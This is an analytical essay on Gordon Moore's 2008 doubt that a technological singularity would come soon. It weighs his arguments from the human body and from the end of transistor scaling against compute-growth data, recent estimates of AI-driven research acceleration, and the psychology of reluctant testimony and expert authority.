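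Pinker attacked the reliance on hardware, saying that processing power was not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". This objection would hold even if Moore's law continued indefinitely, because more computing power would not by itself produce intelligence. He also said that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it is likely, and gave examples from his childhood that had never arrived, such as domed cities and nuclear-powered cars.

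Among the singularity's supporters, Bell came closest to sharing Moore's doubts. He supported the idea in general but had trouble seeing the particular steps by which exponential growth would continue from one stage to the next. Moore also said that he couldn't see how machines would get there. They drew different conclusions from this similar difficulty, which suggests that their earlier feelings about the idea made some difference.

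Of the ten quoted answers, only Fruchterman's mentions Moore's law by name. He used it as an example of a simple measure of progress, and said futurists project such measures much more successfully than changes in human society and experience. So although he found a singularity plausible, he gave a reason to be cautious about predicting one from transistor counts.

Foresight Institute's *Meme that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence gathers support* cites a CNET report on the Intel Developer Forum of August 2008, two months after the special issue. At the forum, Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, supported Kurzweil's idea of a coming singularity, and the company made several bullish statements about computers becoming smarter than people. Moore was by then Intel's chairman emeritus, an honorary position, and his scepticism was a personal opinion that Rattner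 did not share.

### Earlier remarks on machine intelligence

In March 2005, Moore gave reporters a different reason to doubt that computers would come to resemble people. He said the brain works in a dramatically different way from von Neumann computers. A von Neumann computer stores its program and data in memory, and a separate processor fetches the instructions and, in the basic design, carries them out one at a time. Nearly all ordinary computers follow this plan, although modern ones do many things at once.

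The brain uses the same parts to store and process information, rather than separating memory from processor. Neurons work simultaneously, and the brain stores what it has learned largely in the connections between them. In his article for the special report, the science writer John Horgan put the number of neurons at about 100 billion and wrote that a single neuron can connect to as many as 100,000 others. These connections keep forming, strengthening, weakening and disappearing.

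This difference matters for forecasts that compare brains and computers by counting operations. Horgan described one such calculation. If a brain has a quadrillion connections (10<sup>15</sup>) and each handles ten signals a second, it performs 10 quadrillion operations a second. Supercomputers were on course to exceed that figure within a decade. Moravec's estimate from the 1990s was a hundred times lower, but both estimates equate a signal between neurons with a computer operation. Moore's remark is a reason to doubt that equivalence, because two machines that work very differently may do very different things with the same number of operations.

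Some of the experts in the special report had similar doubts. The neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that the brain also computes above and below the level of single neurons, through genetic and hormonal processes among others. If so, its power could be many orders of magnitude greater than the usual estimates. Vinge reported Brooks's suggestion that computation might not be the right metaphor for what the brain does.

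In 2007, Moore sounded more optimistic about what computers would be able to do. He expected people to converse with them as they would with colleagues. This forecast does not require computers to work like brains, and it fits what he told Spectrum the following year, when he allowed that machines might surpass people intellectually and still fall short of them overall.

Moore's 2005 remark is harder to reconcile with that answer. In 2005, he saw the obstacle as the way computers work, which would presumably limit their intelligence. In 2008, he set intelligence aside and pointed to the other things that make up a human being. He may have changed his mind, or he may have answered two different questions, since a machine could become more capable than people without thinking as they do.

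## Whether Moore's reasons count against a singularity

Moore's stated reason for doubting a singularity was about the human body. Other writers have used his remarks on chips to argue that there will be no singularity because transistors will stop shrinking and computers will therefore stop improving. The two arguments are independent, so endless improvement in chips would not refute the argument from the body, nor would robots with perfect hands refute the argument from scaling.

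### The argument from the body

Moore said he did not know why he was a sceptic, so anyone who turns his answer into premises is tidying it up. A fair version is:

1. A singularity requires machines that match human beings as a whole.
2. Skill with the fingers and the rest of the body is part of what they would have to match.
3. Nobody can see how machines would get there.

If all of this is true, a singularity is unlikely for a long time. The weak premise is that a singularity requires a machine that matches the whole human being. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by its intellectual activities alone, so a machine with no body could meet his definition. Moore allowed that machines might become intellectually more capable than people, which is all the definition requires. Someone who grants this and still doubts an intelligence explosion needs another reason, such as that better designs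 keep getting harder to find.

Moore's premise is more plausible for some other definitions of the singularity, and machines' lack of bodily skill is a real objection to those versions. Casti expected machines to become a new species independent of humans, which would have to repair and reproduce itself, presumably with something like hands. Kurzweil's rupture in human history would have to reach farms, factories and hospitals, where much of the work is physical.

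Moore's claim that no route is in sight is hard to assess because he gave no details. Brooks, who built robots for a living, had the opposite impression in the same issue of the magazine. In *The Singularity*, he says he doesn't see why there shouldn't be humanoid robots with "dexterous arms and hands" by the middle of the century. Both men were reporting what they could imagine, but Brooks knew more about the problem.

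Brooks still considered dexterity unsolved 17 years later. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that companies could not teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people at work, because video does not record touch or force. This objection applies to one training method and is compatible with his earlier guess about the middle of the century. It supports Moore's "at least for a long time" better than "never".

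### Physical work as a brake

A defender of Moore could drop the claim about matching the whole human being and argue about speed. However clever a machine is, somebody has to make its chips, build the facilities that house them and run experiments on real materials. If machines can't speed up that work, they can't speed up the whole process by much.

The effect depends on how much of each round of improvement is physical. Suppose a fraction p of the time goes on physical work that takes as long as before, and machines do everything else s times faster. The whole round then becomes

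1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

times as fast. If p is a quarter and s is 10, the gain is about threefold. Even infinitely fast thinking would give only a fourfold gain.

This is the strongest argument for Moore's side, but it doesn't depend much on robots. A machine without fingers could direct human workers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts from a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, roughly the length of one of Moore's chip generations. Poor robots would therefore limit part of the process to the pace of human builders, but they would not stop it.

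Building new equipment would also slow a singularity only if better machines required it. In his article for the 2008 special report, Vinge described an experiment that "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo. He based this possibility partly on malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in minutes in 2003 using existing computers. If a similar improvement in AI could run on existing chips, nobody would have to build anything first.

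Vinge's other argument was an analogy with the rise of human beings, who could change the world far faster than other animals. But early humans had skilled hands as well as large brains, so the analogy can't show that intelligence alone was enough. Moore made much the same point when he said that evolution had produced more than intellectual capability.

### Machines that do AI research

AI research is a natural place to look for Good's feedback, because people do most of it on computers. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes how the work changed at the company. At first, staff wrote all the code themselves. From 2023 they copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about Anthropic's account, Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before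 the company released a preview of its coding tool.

That doesn't mean Claude does 80% of the research. A person may still decide what to build, which experiments to run and whether to believe the results. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected some figures that come closer to research itself:

- Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at making decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, while the company's 2025 models had managed 50%.
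- In an Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute (computing power) that it used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

All of these figures come from companies that sell the models. OpenAI's figure may also be less impressive than it sounds, because a share that grows 100-fold must start at 1% or less. Independent evidence is weaker. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed technical workers, who thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In published tests, the models generally beat people at optimization problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging.

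Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues dispute this. Even if machines did all the research, progress would slow if new ideas became harder to find quickly enough, or if something else the research needs ran short. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips. In their model, this happens if

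r × u × c > 1.

Here r is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Efficiency is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model of a given ability. The second factor, u, is the proportional gain in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The last factor, c, is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7.

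Efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The historical relation between computing power and test scores gives a c of about 6.5. The acceleration is therefore self-sustaining only if u exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must make research more than about 15% more productive.

To estimate u, they took two Claude models released since February 2025 that are 16 points apart, and assumed that the newer one gives the fourfold gain in the survey. This gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. To reach it, research would have needed to become nearly 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

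The conclusion is sensitive to r. In one estimate listed in the paper, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, r becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the estimate of 9%. But the fourfold gain is very probably exaggerated, as noted in the paper. Engineers who write code four times as fast also do not produce four times as much research, because experiments take computing power too. A twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. The feedback was therefore probably too weak to sustain itself, but nobody has measured it well enough to be sure.

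It may also be getting stronger. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. A system can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be fast while the number is still below 1, so the recent speed of progress is a poor guide to whether Good's explosion has begun.

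Several things could stop an acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, since many observers think agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. Speeding up one part of the work may also speed up the whole only slightly. If training a model involves two necessary steps that cost the same, making one free only halves the total cost.

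Cunningham and colleagues discuss some physical bottlenecks, but not dexterity. They cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, so faster researchers would soon need more chips. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The paper leaves progress in hardware, where factories and dexterity would matter most, to future work.

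The paper also separates narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that affect the rest of the economy. Machines might improve rapidly at mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but slowly at everything else. This is the closest idea in current research to Moore's "overall gap". Such uneven progress would leave Good's explosion possible, at least in a narrow form, but limit how much of human life it changed.

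### The argument from scaling

Markoff (2016) wrote in the New York Times that the notion of the singularity "is predicated on Moore's Law". If he was right, the end of the law would remove the basis for expecting a singularity. In this argument, only the claim that the law would end comes from Moore. Whether the end of the law counts against a particular forecast of a singularity depends on how that forecast relies on the law.

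Moravec's argument required computing power to keep getting cheaper only until it matched his estimate for the brain. His early target was an affordable computer that could do ten trillion operations a second, and by the late 2010s a graphics card that cost less than $1,000 could do that many simple calculations. Supercomputers passed the larger figure in Horgan's article, 10 quadrillion operations a second, in 2011. A limit on transistors can no longer prevent computers from reaching either figure. The absence of a humanlike machine in 2011 is evidence against the idea that enough hardware would quickly lead to one, but that objection is separate from the limit on transistors.

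Kurzweil's forecast is more vulnerable to Moore's reasons, because it needs growth to continue until 2045. If the computing power that $1,000 buys had doubled every year from 2001, it would grow about 18-trillion-fold by then. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the increase over the same 44 years would be about 40-million-fold, or less than a 400,000th as much. Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep falling, so his own forecast implies an even larger increase than annual doubling. He could still reply that growth can continue after one technology reaches its limits, but the next technology would have to arrive in time.

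Good's argument does not assume any trend in hardware, so the end of Moore's law would not rule out the intelligence explosion he described. It would only make the first ultraintelligent machine, and each improvement after it, harder to achieve.

Vinge combined the two approaches. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a copy of his 1993 essay, describes a mechanism much like Good's, in which intelligent machines create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". But he took his dates largely from the hardware trend. His *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) describes one future in which hardware levels off and programmers finally have time to do things properly, and another in which exponential growth continues and leads to a singularity. A limit on transistors therefore casts doubt on Vinge's dates more than on his mechanism.

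There is one way in which such a limit could hurt the mechanism too. Some improvements in AI algorithms work well only on very large computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. Self-improvement would stall until somebody built a bigger computer. Research has found that past progress did favour large computers, though nobody knows whether this is a fact about algorithms or a result of companies looking for methods that suited the growing computers they had.

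### Nordmann's criticism and Vinge's answer

Nordmann attacked the use of trends more generally. He pointed out that chipmakers had never denied that Moore's law would reach physical limits, whereas believers in the singularity extended it indefinitely. These believers also applied its growth curve to nanotechnology, biotechnology and the study of the mind, which he called extrapolating an extrapolation.

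His best example is a device that sends signals from a person's brain to a computer. In 2002, users could send 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, or five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 the device would be as fast as speech. The two measurements can't support this, because the forecast depends almost entirely on which curve one draws through them. A straight line gives about 22 letters a minute in 2020, while exponential growth gives about 179,000. Ordinary speech is around 750. Neither curve reflects the intense concentration that users needed to send each bit, which Nordmann considered the real obstacle.

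He also doubted that technology had accelerated at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% in her lifetime. He thought the inventions of his own lifetime had made far less difference. This is a fair challenge to Kurzweil, who claims that progress has been accelerating for a very long time. It doesn't affect Good's argument, since a machine could start to improve itself as easily after a century of slow progress as after a century of fast progress. A reader made this point in a comment below the article, calling past acceleration supporting evidence and not a necessary condition.

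Vinge conceded that trends are a poor basis for outright forecasts, but thought that life's long tendency towards greater complexity and the improvement of hardware at least made a singularity possible. He also described routes that depend much less on computers, such as drugs or other treatments that improve the brain directly. He borrowed an image from the economist Robin Hanson, in which tasks that only people can do are land and machines are a rising sea. By the end of the 1900s the land had shrunk from a continent to an archipelago, and Vinge asked whether any of the remaining tasks would stay beyond the reach of machines.

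This answers Nordmann only in part. Vinge argued that a singularity was possible and also gave a date for it, which takes more evidence. In the same article he stood by 2030, a date he had originally based on the trend that he now said could not support a forecast.

### Where the growth in computing comes from

The argument from scaling also assumes that computing power for AI grows because transistors shrink. That is mostly untrue. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If transistor density doubled every two years, it would grow by a factor of √2, or 1.41, each year. Growth factors multiply, so the way to compare them is by their logarithms. Density would supply

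ln 1.41 / ln 5 = 0.34 / 1.61,

or about a fifth of the growth.

Even that is generous, because density now takes more than two years to double. The table shows the same calculation with slower rates, along with two other measures from Epoch AI.

| What grows | Growth per year | Share of fivefold growth, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Density, doubling every 2 years | 1.41 | 22% |
| Density, doubling every 3.5 years, as from the 2005 Itanium to the 2023 Nvidia chip | 1.22 | 12% |
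| Density, rising 15% every 2 to 3 years, as at TSMC recently | 1.05 to 1.07 | 3 to 4% |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 25% |
| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5 | 78% |

The last two rows add up to slightly more than 100% because they cover different periods. They show that more than three quarters of the growth came from higher spending, and that chips have improved much faster than density alone would allow. Designers have managed this partly by having chips calculate with shorter, less precise numbers and by giving more of the silicon to the operations that AI uses most.

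Another breakdown by Epoch AI divides the growth in training compute by hardware and training time rather than by spending. For large models trained since 2018, the speed of each chip rose by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of training by 1.53. On a log scale, these account for about 27%, 41% and 33% of the combined growth. The 1.41 happens to equal the annual growth rate in Moore's 1975 version of the law, but it measures calculations per second on each chip, not transistors per chip.

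Better algorithms add to this growth. By one estimate, they cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. If that is right, effective computing power grows fifteenfold a year rather than fivefold, and density increasing at its recent rate would supply only 2 to 3% of that.

Companies can't keep lengthening training runs for much longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't economically worthwhile, and that the leading models will reach this length around 2027. Training time has recently grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. If it stopped growing, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster.

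The supply of AI chips grows more slowly still, with the total computing power of those sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year. The leading laboratories have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI expects that to end within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total production. Over five years, 2.5-fold annual growth multiplies computing power by about 98, compared with 3,125 for fivefold growth.

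Even the slower pace runs into the kind of limit that Moore described when he plotted chip revenue against the world economy. Spending on AI data centres and equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before, spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year. It would pass $100 trillion, close to the output of the whole world, in about nine years, or in only five if chips stopped getting better value. Growth must slow well before then, probably because money or electricity runs short before the size of atoms becomes the limit.

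A transistor limit would therefore have little effect on AI while spending is still rising quickly. It would matter more once companies can't increase their budgets, because they could then get more computing power only from better chips, and increasing transistor density is one of the main ways to improve chips.

### A successor to silicon

Moore doubted that another technology would replace silicon when its transistors stopped shrinking. The industry had spent more than $100 billion on research to get silicon chips to where they were, and a new technology would have to match that progress almost in one step before anyone had a reason to switch. In the April 2005 interview he added that making one tiny device was different from connecting billions of them. He expected nanotechnology to have some effect, but not to replace electronics in the foreseeable future.

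Kurzweil, by contrast, expected three-dimensional circuits built from molecules to replace the flat silicon chip, just as earlier computing technologies had replaced one another.

The earlier replacements are weaker evidence than Kurzweil suggests. When transistors replaced vacuum tubes, the computer industry was small and had much less invested in the old technology. A new technology today has to compete with chips that have tens of billions of working transistors.

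On the other hand, Moore's "one step" requirement is too strict. Silicon chips did not have to beat separate transistors at everything when they first appeared. They sold to buyers who would pay extra for small size and reliability, such as the makers of Minuteman missiles, and became cheap later. A new kind of device could start with similar customers and improve from there, as long as it was clearly better than silicon in some use.

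So far the industry has changed silicon chips piece by piece instead of replacing them. The hafnium insulator and the three-sided gate were both added to otherwise familiar transistors, so manufacturers could keep most of their equipment and knowledge. The stacked transistors now in development would extend chips into the third dimension, as Kurzweil expected, but they would still be made of silicon by the companies that already make chips.

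## Why Moore's doubts were quoted, and how much they prove

Moore gave IEEE Spectrum a short answer that he could not fully explain, and writers were still quoting it when he died 15 years later. Most of them cared more about who he was than about his reason. A well-known person's opinion can be evidence, but how much it proves depends on what that person could know.

### From the magazine to the death notices

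The most widely read use of Moore's answer is probably a sentence in Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity*. An archived copy names four people who dispute the plausibility of a singularity: Hawkins, John Holland, Jaron Lanier and Moore, "whose Moore's Law is often cited in support of the concept". The copy mentions events of 2012, but the sentence probably dates from 9 September 2011 or earlier, because that is the access date of its two references, both to the 2008 special report. The sentence was still in the article in October 2026, with a longer list of doubters that included Pinker and Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft.

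The phrase "dispute the plausibility" is stronger than Moore's own claim that a singularity was unlikely for a long time, and the sentence neither quotes him nor gives his reason. Moore is also the only person on the list whose work is described, so a reader could easily conclude that he had examined the argument from his law to a singularity and rejected it, although the law does not appear in his quoted answer. Bostrom said that one of the sentence's two references, the chart of believers and doubters, misrepresented him.

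The clause about the law is accurate in itself. *Anticipating the singularity*, a blog post from August 2008, attributes Kurzweil's forecast to the persistent growth in computing power that Moore had described.

In their project, the Stanford University students used both of Moore's doubts against Kurzweil. They first cited a 2005 interview in which Moore said his law could not last because of "the nature of exponentials". They argued that technology follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, as world population growth has begun to do. But an S-curve could level off far above human intelligence as easily as below it, so Moore's remark doesn't help them unless they can also say where the curve levels off.

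They then turned to his 2008 answer and wrote that Moore recognized that a machine capable of repeatedly improving itself would need more than "just the intellectual capability". Moore had used those words about human evolution and said nothing about self-improvement. The students also left out his concession that machines might become intellectually more capable than people, which would have weakened their case because such machines could presumably help design better ones.

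Future Timeline's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023)* (2023), a notice published the day after Moore's death, quotes his 2008 answer at length, including his admission that he did not know why he felt that way. Just before the answer, the notice quotes a member of an online singularity forum with more than 270,000 users: "His law practically gave rise to this community." The writer then introduces Moore's doubt with the words "somewhat ironically", but it is ironic only if one expects the author of the law to believe in the singularity.

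The same notice claims that Moore's law could continue for another 200 years. After a hundred more doublings, a chip with 80 billion transistors would have about 10<sup>41</sup>. Even with one atom per transistor, that would take a cube of silicon more than 12 kilometres on each side. The notice repeats Moore's doubt about the singularity but overlooks his doubt about the law, a subject he knew far better.

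### Why the quotation persuades

Psychologists have studied reluctant testimony, meaning statements that go against the speaker's apparent interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had students read an argument by either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

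Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, tested an explanation for results like this one. Students read a political speech in favour of protecting the environment, along with information about the speaker or his audience that led some of them to expect him to support business instead. These students thought he was less biased than the other students did, and moved further towards his position. People tend to assume that the facts persuaded a speaker when they can't put his message down to what suits him or his listeners.

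Readers may draw the same inference from Moore's quotation. Those who think of him as the founder of the singularity movement's favourite trend will expect him to support the singularity, and may conclude that he had a compelling reason not to.

Later research compared reluctant, neutral and biased sources. People found biased sources less trustworthy and less persuasive than the other two, and responded to them with more unfavourable thoughts and fewer favourable ones. The researchers found no significant difference between reluctant and neutral sources. A small difference might still exist, but the result gives no reason to trust a reluctant witness more than one who has nothing at stake.

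A well-known name also matters more when readers don't examine the argument. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman told 145 students about a plan to make them pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some heard that it would start the following year, and others in ten years, after they had left. The quality of the arguments had more influence on students who would have to take the exam, while the others were influenced more by whether the source was an expert commission or a high-school class. Most people who read an encyclopedia entry on the singularity have no immediate stake in it, and the sentence about Moore contains no argument for them to assess.

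These experiments measured what people believed, and none tested whether the speaker was right. The criminal was more convincing when he argued for stronger courts, but he knew no more about courts.

### Whether Moore was a reluctant witness

American courts have a strict version of this idea. They normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for a statement against interest if the person who made it is unavailable to testify. The statement must have been so damaging to that person, for example financially or legally, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

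Moore's doubt about the singularity would not meet this standard, because he had no stake in the question, although his name made him look like a reluctant witness. According to Future Timeline, he had retired from Intel in 2006, two years before he spoke to the magazine. His reputation and fortune still came from chips, but customers did not buy Intel's processors because they expected a singularity. He also had no earlier claim to retract, since he had presented his law as an observation about manufacturing and never as a step towards superhuman machines.

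His statements about the end of Moore's law are harder to judge. Intel benefited when customers and investors believed that chips would keep improving, so a warning from its co-founder could have hurt the company. But other engineers, including some at Intel, had published papers about the same limits. Moore also usually said that the end was at least several years away and that designers would still have plenty to do afterwards, neither of which was likely to frighten customers.

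The best evidence that Moore voiced his doubts reluctantly is the warning about finer lines that he gave optical engineers in 1995. He was still Intel's chairman then, and became chairman emeritus, an honorary title, in 1997. But even this warning, which proved wrong, may have served Intel, since the company needed better printing equipment and his audience could develop it.

That mistake shows the main limit of reluctant testimony. When someone speaks against their own interest, it is good evidence that they are sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right, because a sincere witness can still be mistaken. Nobody seems to have accused Moore of hiding his real opinion about chips or the singularity, so proof of his sincerity would add very little. How much his doubts prove depends on how much he knew.

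### Whether he was an expert

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a non-specialist can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at their arguments, what other experts think, how qualified judges rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday argument, proposed similar questions in *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997), including whether the person is an expert in the claim's field and whether the claim rests on evidence.

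The table applies these tests to Moore's two doubts.

| Test | Moore's law will end | No singularity for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Chipmaking, where he spent his career | Mainly artificial intelligence, where he did no research |
| Argument | Physical and economic limits that others can check | An impression, followed by a reason about the human body |
| Other experts | Broad agreement that limits exist, less about when they would matter | Divided |
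| Interests | If anything, a reason to be optimistic | None that is obvious |
| Track record | Mixed, but better after 2003 | Almost none |

Moore is a much better source on chips. His record there was uneven but is long enough to judge, and in public he usually explained which limit he meant. By 2005 he was no longer running Intel and based part of his outlook on conversations with its researchers. This does not count heavily against him, because a former chief executive who asks the right engineers may know more about the next few generations of chips than an engineer who works on a single problem.

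Moore's argument that no physical quantity can grow exponentially forever is equally strong whoever makes it. His expertise matters only for questions the argument can't settle, such as how soon the limits would arrive and whether progress would stop suddenly.

His experience was much less relevant to the singularity. Designing and selling processors doesn't teach anyone what a program would need to equal a person, or how fast machines could improve one another. In 2007 Moore did forecast that people would converse with computers as they would with colleagues, and chatbots have since made that largely true. But one successful forecast about what machines would do is little evidence that he could judge what they would not do.

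Moore's admission that he didn't know why he was a sceptic would matter less if he had been speaking about chips. Experienced people can often recognize a problem before they can explain it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that such judgements deserve trust only if the subject has regularities that a person can learn and the person has had long practice with clear feedback. Chipmaking gave Moore both, as a new manufacturing process every two or three years showed him whether he had been right. He had no such practice with singularities, because none had ever happened.

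### Whether an AI researcher would have known better

Artificial intelligence researchers have a poor record of predicting when AI will reach human level, so quoting one of them instead of Moore would not necessarily have been better. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of that date. Experts and non-experts made similar forecasts, and both often put the date 15 to 25 years in the future. Predictions current at the time also looked much like older ones that had already failed.

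Armstrong and Sotala also checked the suspicion that people predict human-level AI just soon enough to see it themselves. They compared forecasts with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no support for it. Zorpette had made a similar charge against believers in the singularity, so the result weakens one reason for dismissing them as biased, though it doesn't show that they were right.

Experts can be wrong even when predicting their own work. Wood (2008), in *The Singularity will go mainstream*, describes a talk by Dharmendra Modha, who managed a computing laboratory at IBM. Modha said that his team had simulated a rat's brain at a tenth of its natural speed, and that he expected to simulate a whole human brain at full speed by 2018. Nobody had done so by then. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a rat's about 200 million, so his team had to simulate 430 times as many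 neurons, ten times faster. If the computing needed is proportional to the number of neurons, that required a 4,300-fold improvement in ten years, or a doubling about every ten months.

AI researchers have also disagreed about the central argument for a singularity. In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Of those who answered, 29% thought it likely or quite likely, 21% thought the chances about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Moore's scepticism was therefore not unusual among specialists of that period. But the question was about whether the argument was correct, not when a singularity might happen, and the survey predates the recent advances in AI.

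Moore was not an expert in AI, so his answer adds little to what specialists had already said. That does not show he was wrong. Many specialists shared his doubts, and they would not have been much more reliable about the date.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem describes how much someone's testimony should change another person's opinion. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

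new odds = old odds × P(testimony if the claim is true) / P(testimony if the claim is false).

The numbers in the rest of this example are invented, and nobody has measured them for Moore.

Take the claim that chipmakers will run into serious physical limits within 15 years. Suppose someone with Moore's knowledge would predict this 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. His prediction is then three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A reader who started at even odds (50%) would move to 3 to 1 (75%).

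A person with no special knowledge of AI might express doubt about a singularity 60% of the time if there will be none for a long time, and 45% of the time if one will come sooner. Their doubt is only 1.33 times as likely in the first case, so it would raise a reader's confidence that there will be no singularity for a long time from 50% to 57%.

| Probability before hearing the witness | After testimony 3 times likelier if true | After testimony 1.33 times likelier if true |
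|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% | 57% |
| 80% | 92% | 84% |

By the same arithmetic, sincerity adds little. Suppose that 30% of such witnesses would express doubt whatever they really believed, because it suited them. Doubt would then be 72% likely if the claim were true and 61.5% likely if it were false, a ratio of 1.17, which would move a reader from 50% to 54%. A witness who was certainly sincere would move the same reader to 57%, so even perfect evidence that Moore meant what he said would add only three percentage points.

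Selection can make a quotation almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a magazine asks ten well-known people, each with the same 60% and 45% chances of expressing doubt, and their answers are independent. At least one of them will express doubt 99.99% of the time if the claim is true and 99.75% of the time if it is false. A writer who wants a famous sceptic will nearly always find one, so learning that one exists should raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to less than 50.1%.

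This problem affects a list of doubters more than it affects Moore. Believers in the singularity would very likely have quoted him if he had agreed with them, so people would have heard his opinion either way. But readers of an encyclopedia sentence that names only sceptics can't tell how many people of similar standing took the other side.

Repeating the quotation also adds no evidence. Goldman points out that agreement among experts adds evidence only when they formed their opinions at least partly independently. Wikipedia, the Stanford students and Future Timeline all drew on the same answer Moore gave in 2008, so together they count as one piece of testimony.

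### Rattner, a contrary authority

People on the other side can also quote a chip expert. Justin Rattner, then Intel's technology chief, supported Kurzweil's idea in a talk at the company's developer conference on 21 August 2008. He defined the singularity as the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence, and said "it might be only a few decades away" because technology was advancing exponentially. His first example was Moore's law, which he described as one of Kurzweil's growth curves.

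Rattner's words were more cautious than later accounts of them. Intel (2008) headlined its press release "Intel CTO Says Gap between Humans, Machines Will Close by 2050", but in the text Rattner says only that "there is speculation" that machines could overtake people in their ability to reason. Eight days after the talk, KurzweilAI's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) reported that Rattner "thinks the gap between humans and machines will close by 2050". This presented speculation as Rattner's belief, much as the students' version changed Moore's "at least for a long time" to "ever".

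The date probably didn't come from a calculation either. Intel was celebrating its 40th anniversary that year, and Rattner told his audience he would look forward 40 years instead of back. That gives 2048, close to the 2050 in the headline.

In October Rattner spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Jose, as Modha (2008) confirms in *Singularity Summit 2008*. The full press release, reposted by craschworks (2008) under the same title, lists IEEE Spectrum, which had published Moore's doubt, as a partner of the event. It also says that Rattner would examine whether a singularity was plausible. Wood, who was in the audience, gives the talk's title as "Countdown to Singularity: accelerating the pace of technological innovation at Intel", but the content he describes is mostly about hardware, including breakthroughs likely to keep Moore's law going until at least 2020 and plans for trillions of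 small digital radios. The title could easily suggest that Rattner argued the singularity was coming, although Wood's summary doesn't include such an argument.

Rattner does no better than Moore on the tests of expertise. Wood was impressed by Rattner's understanding of semiconductors, but that was also Moore's field. Rattner also had a clearer interest in what he said. He still worked for Intel, which would benefit if computers kept getting more powerful, and at the August conference he was addressing developers whose future products might need its chips.

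Rattner gave more evidence than Moore on whether machines could match human fingers and bodies. Moore had said he couldn't see how they would. At the August event, Rattner demonstrated two prototype robots, one with a hand that could sense objects electrically before touching them and another that could follow commands as general as "please clean this mess". But the prototypes show only that engineers at the company Moore founded were already working on the problem, and Rattner himself said that robots still had to learn to handle objects in cluttered places.

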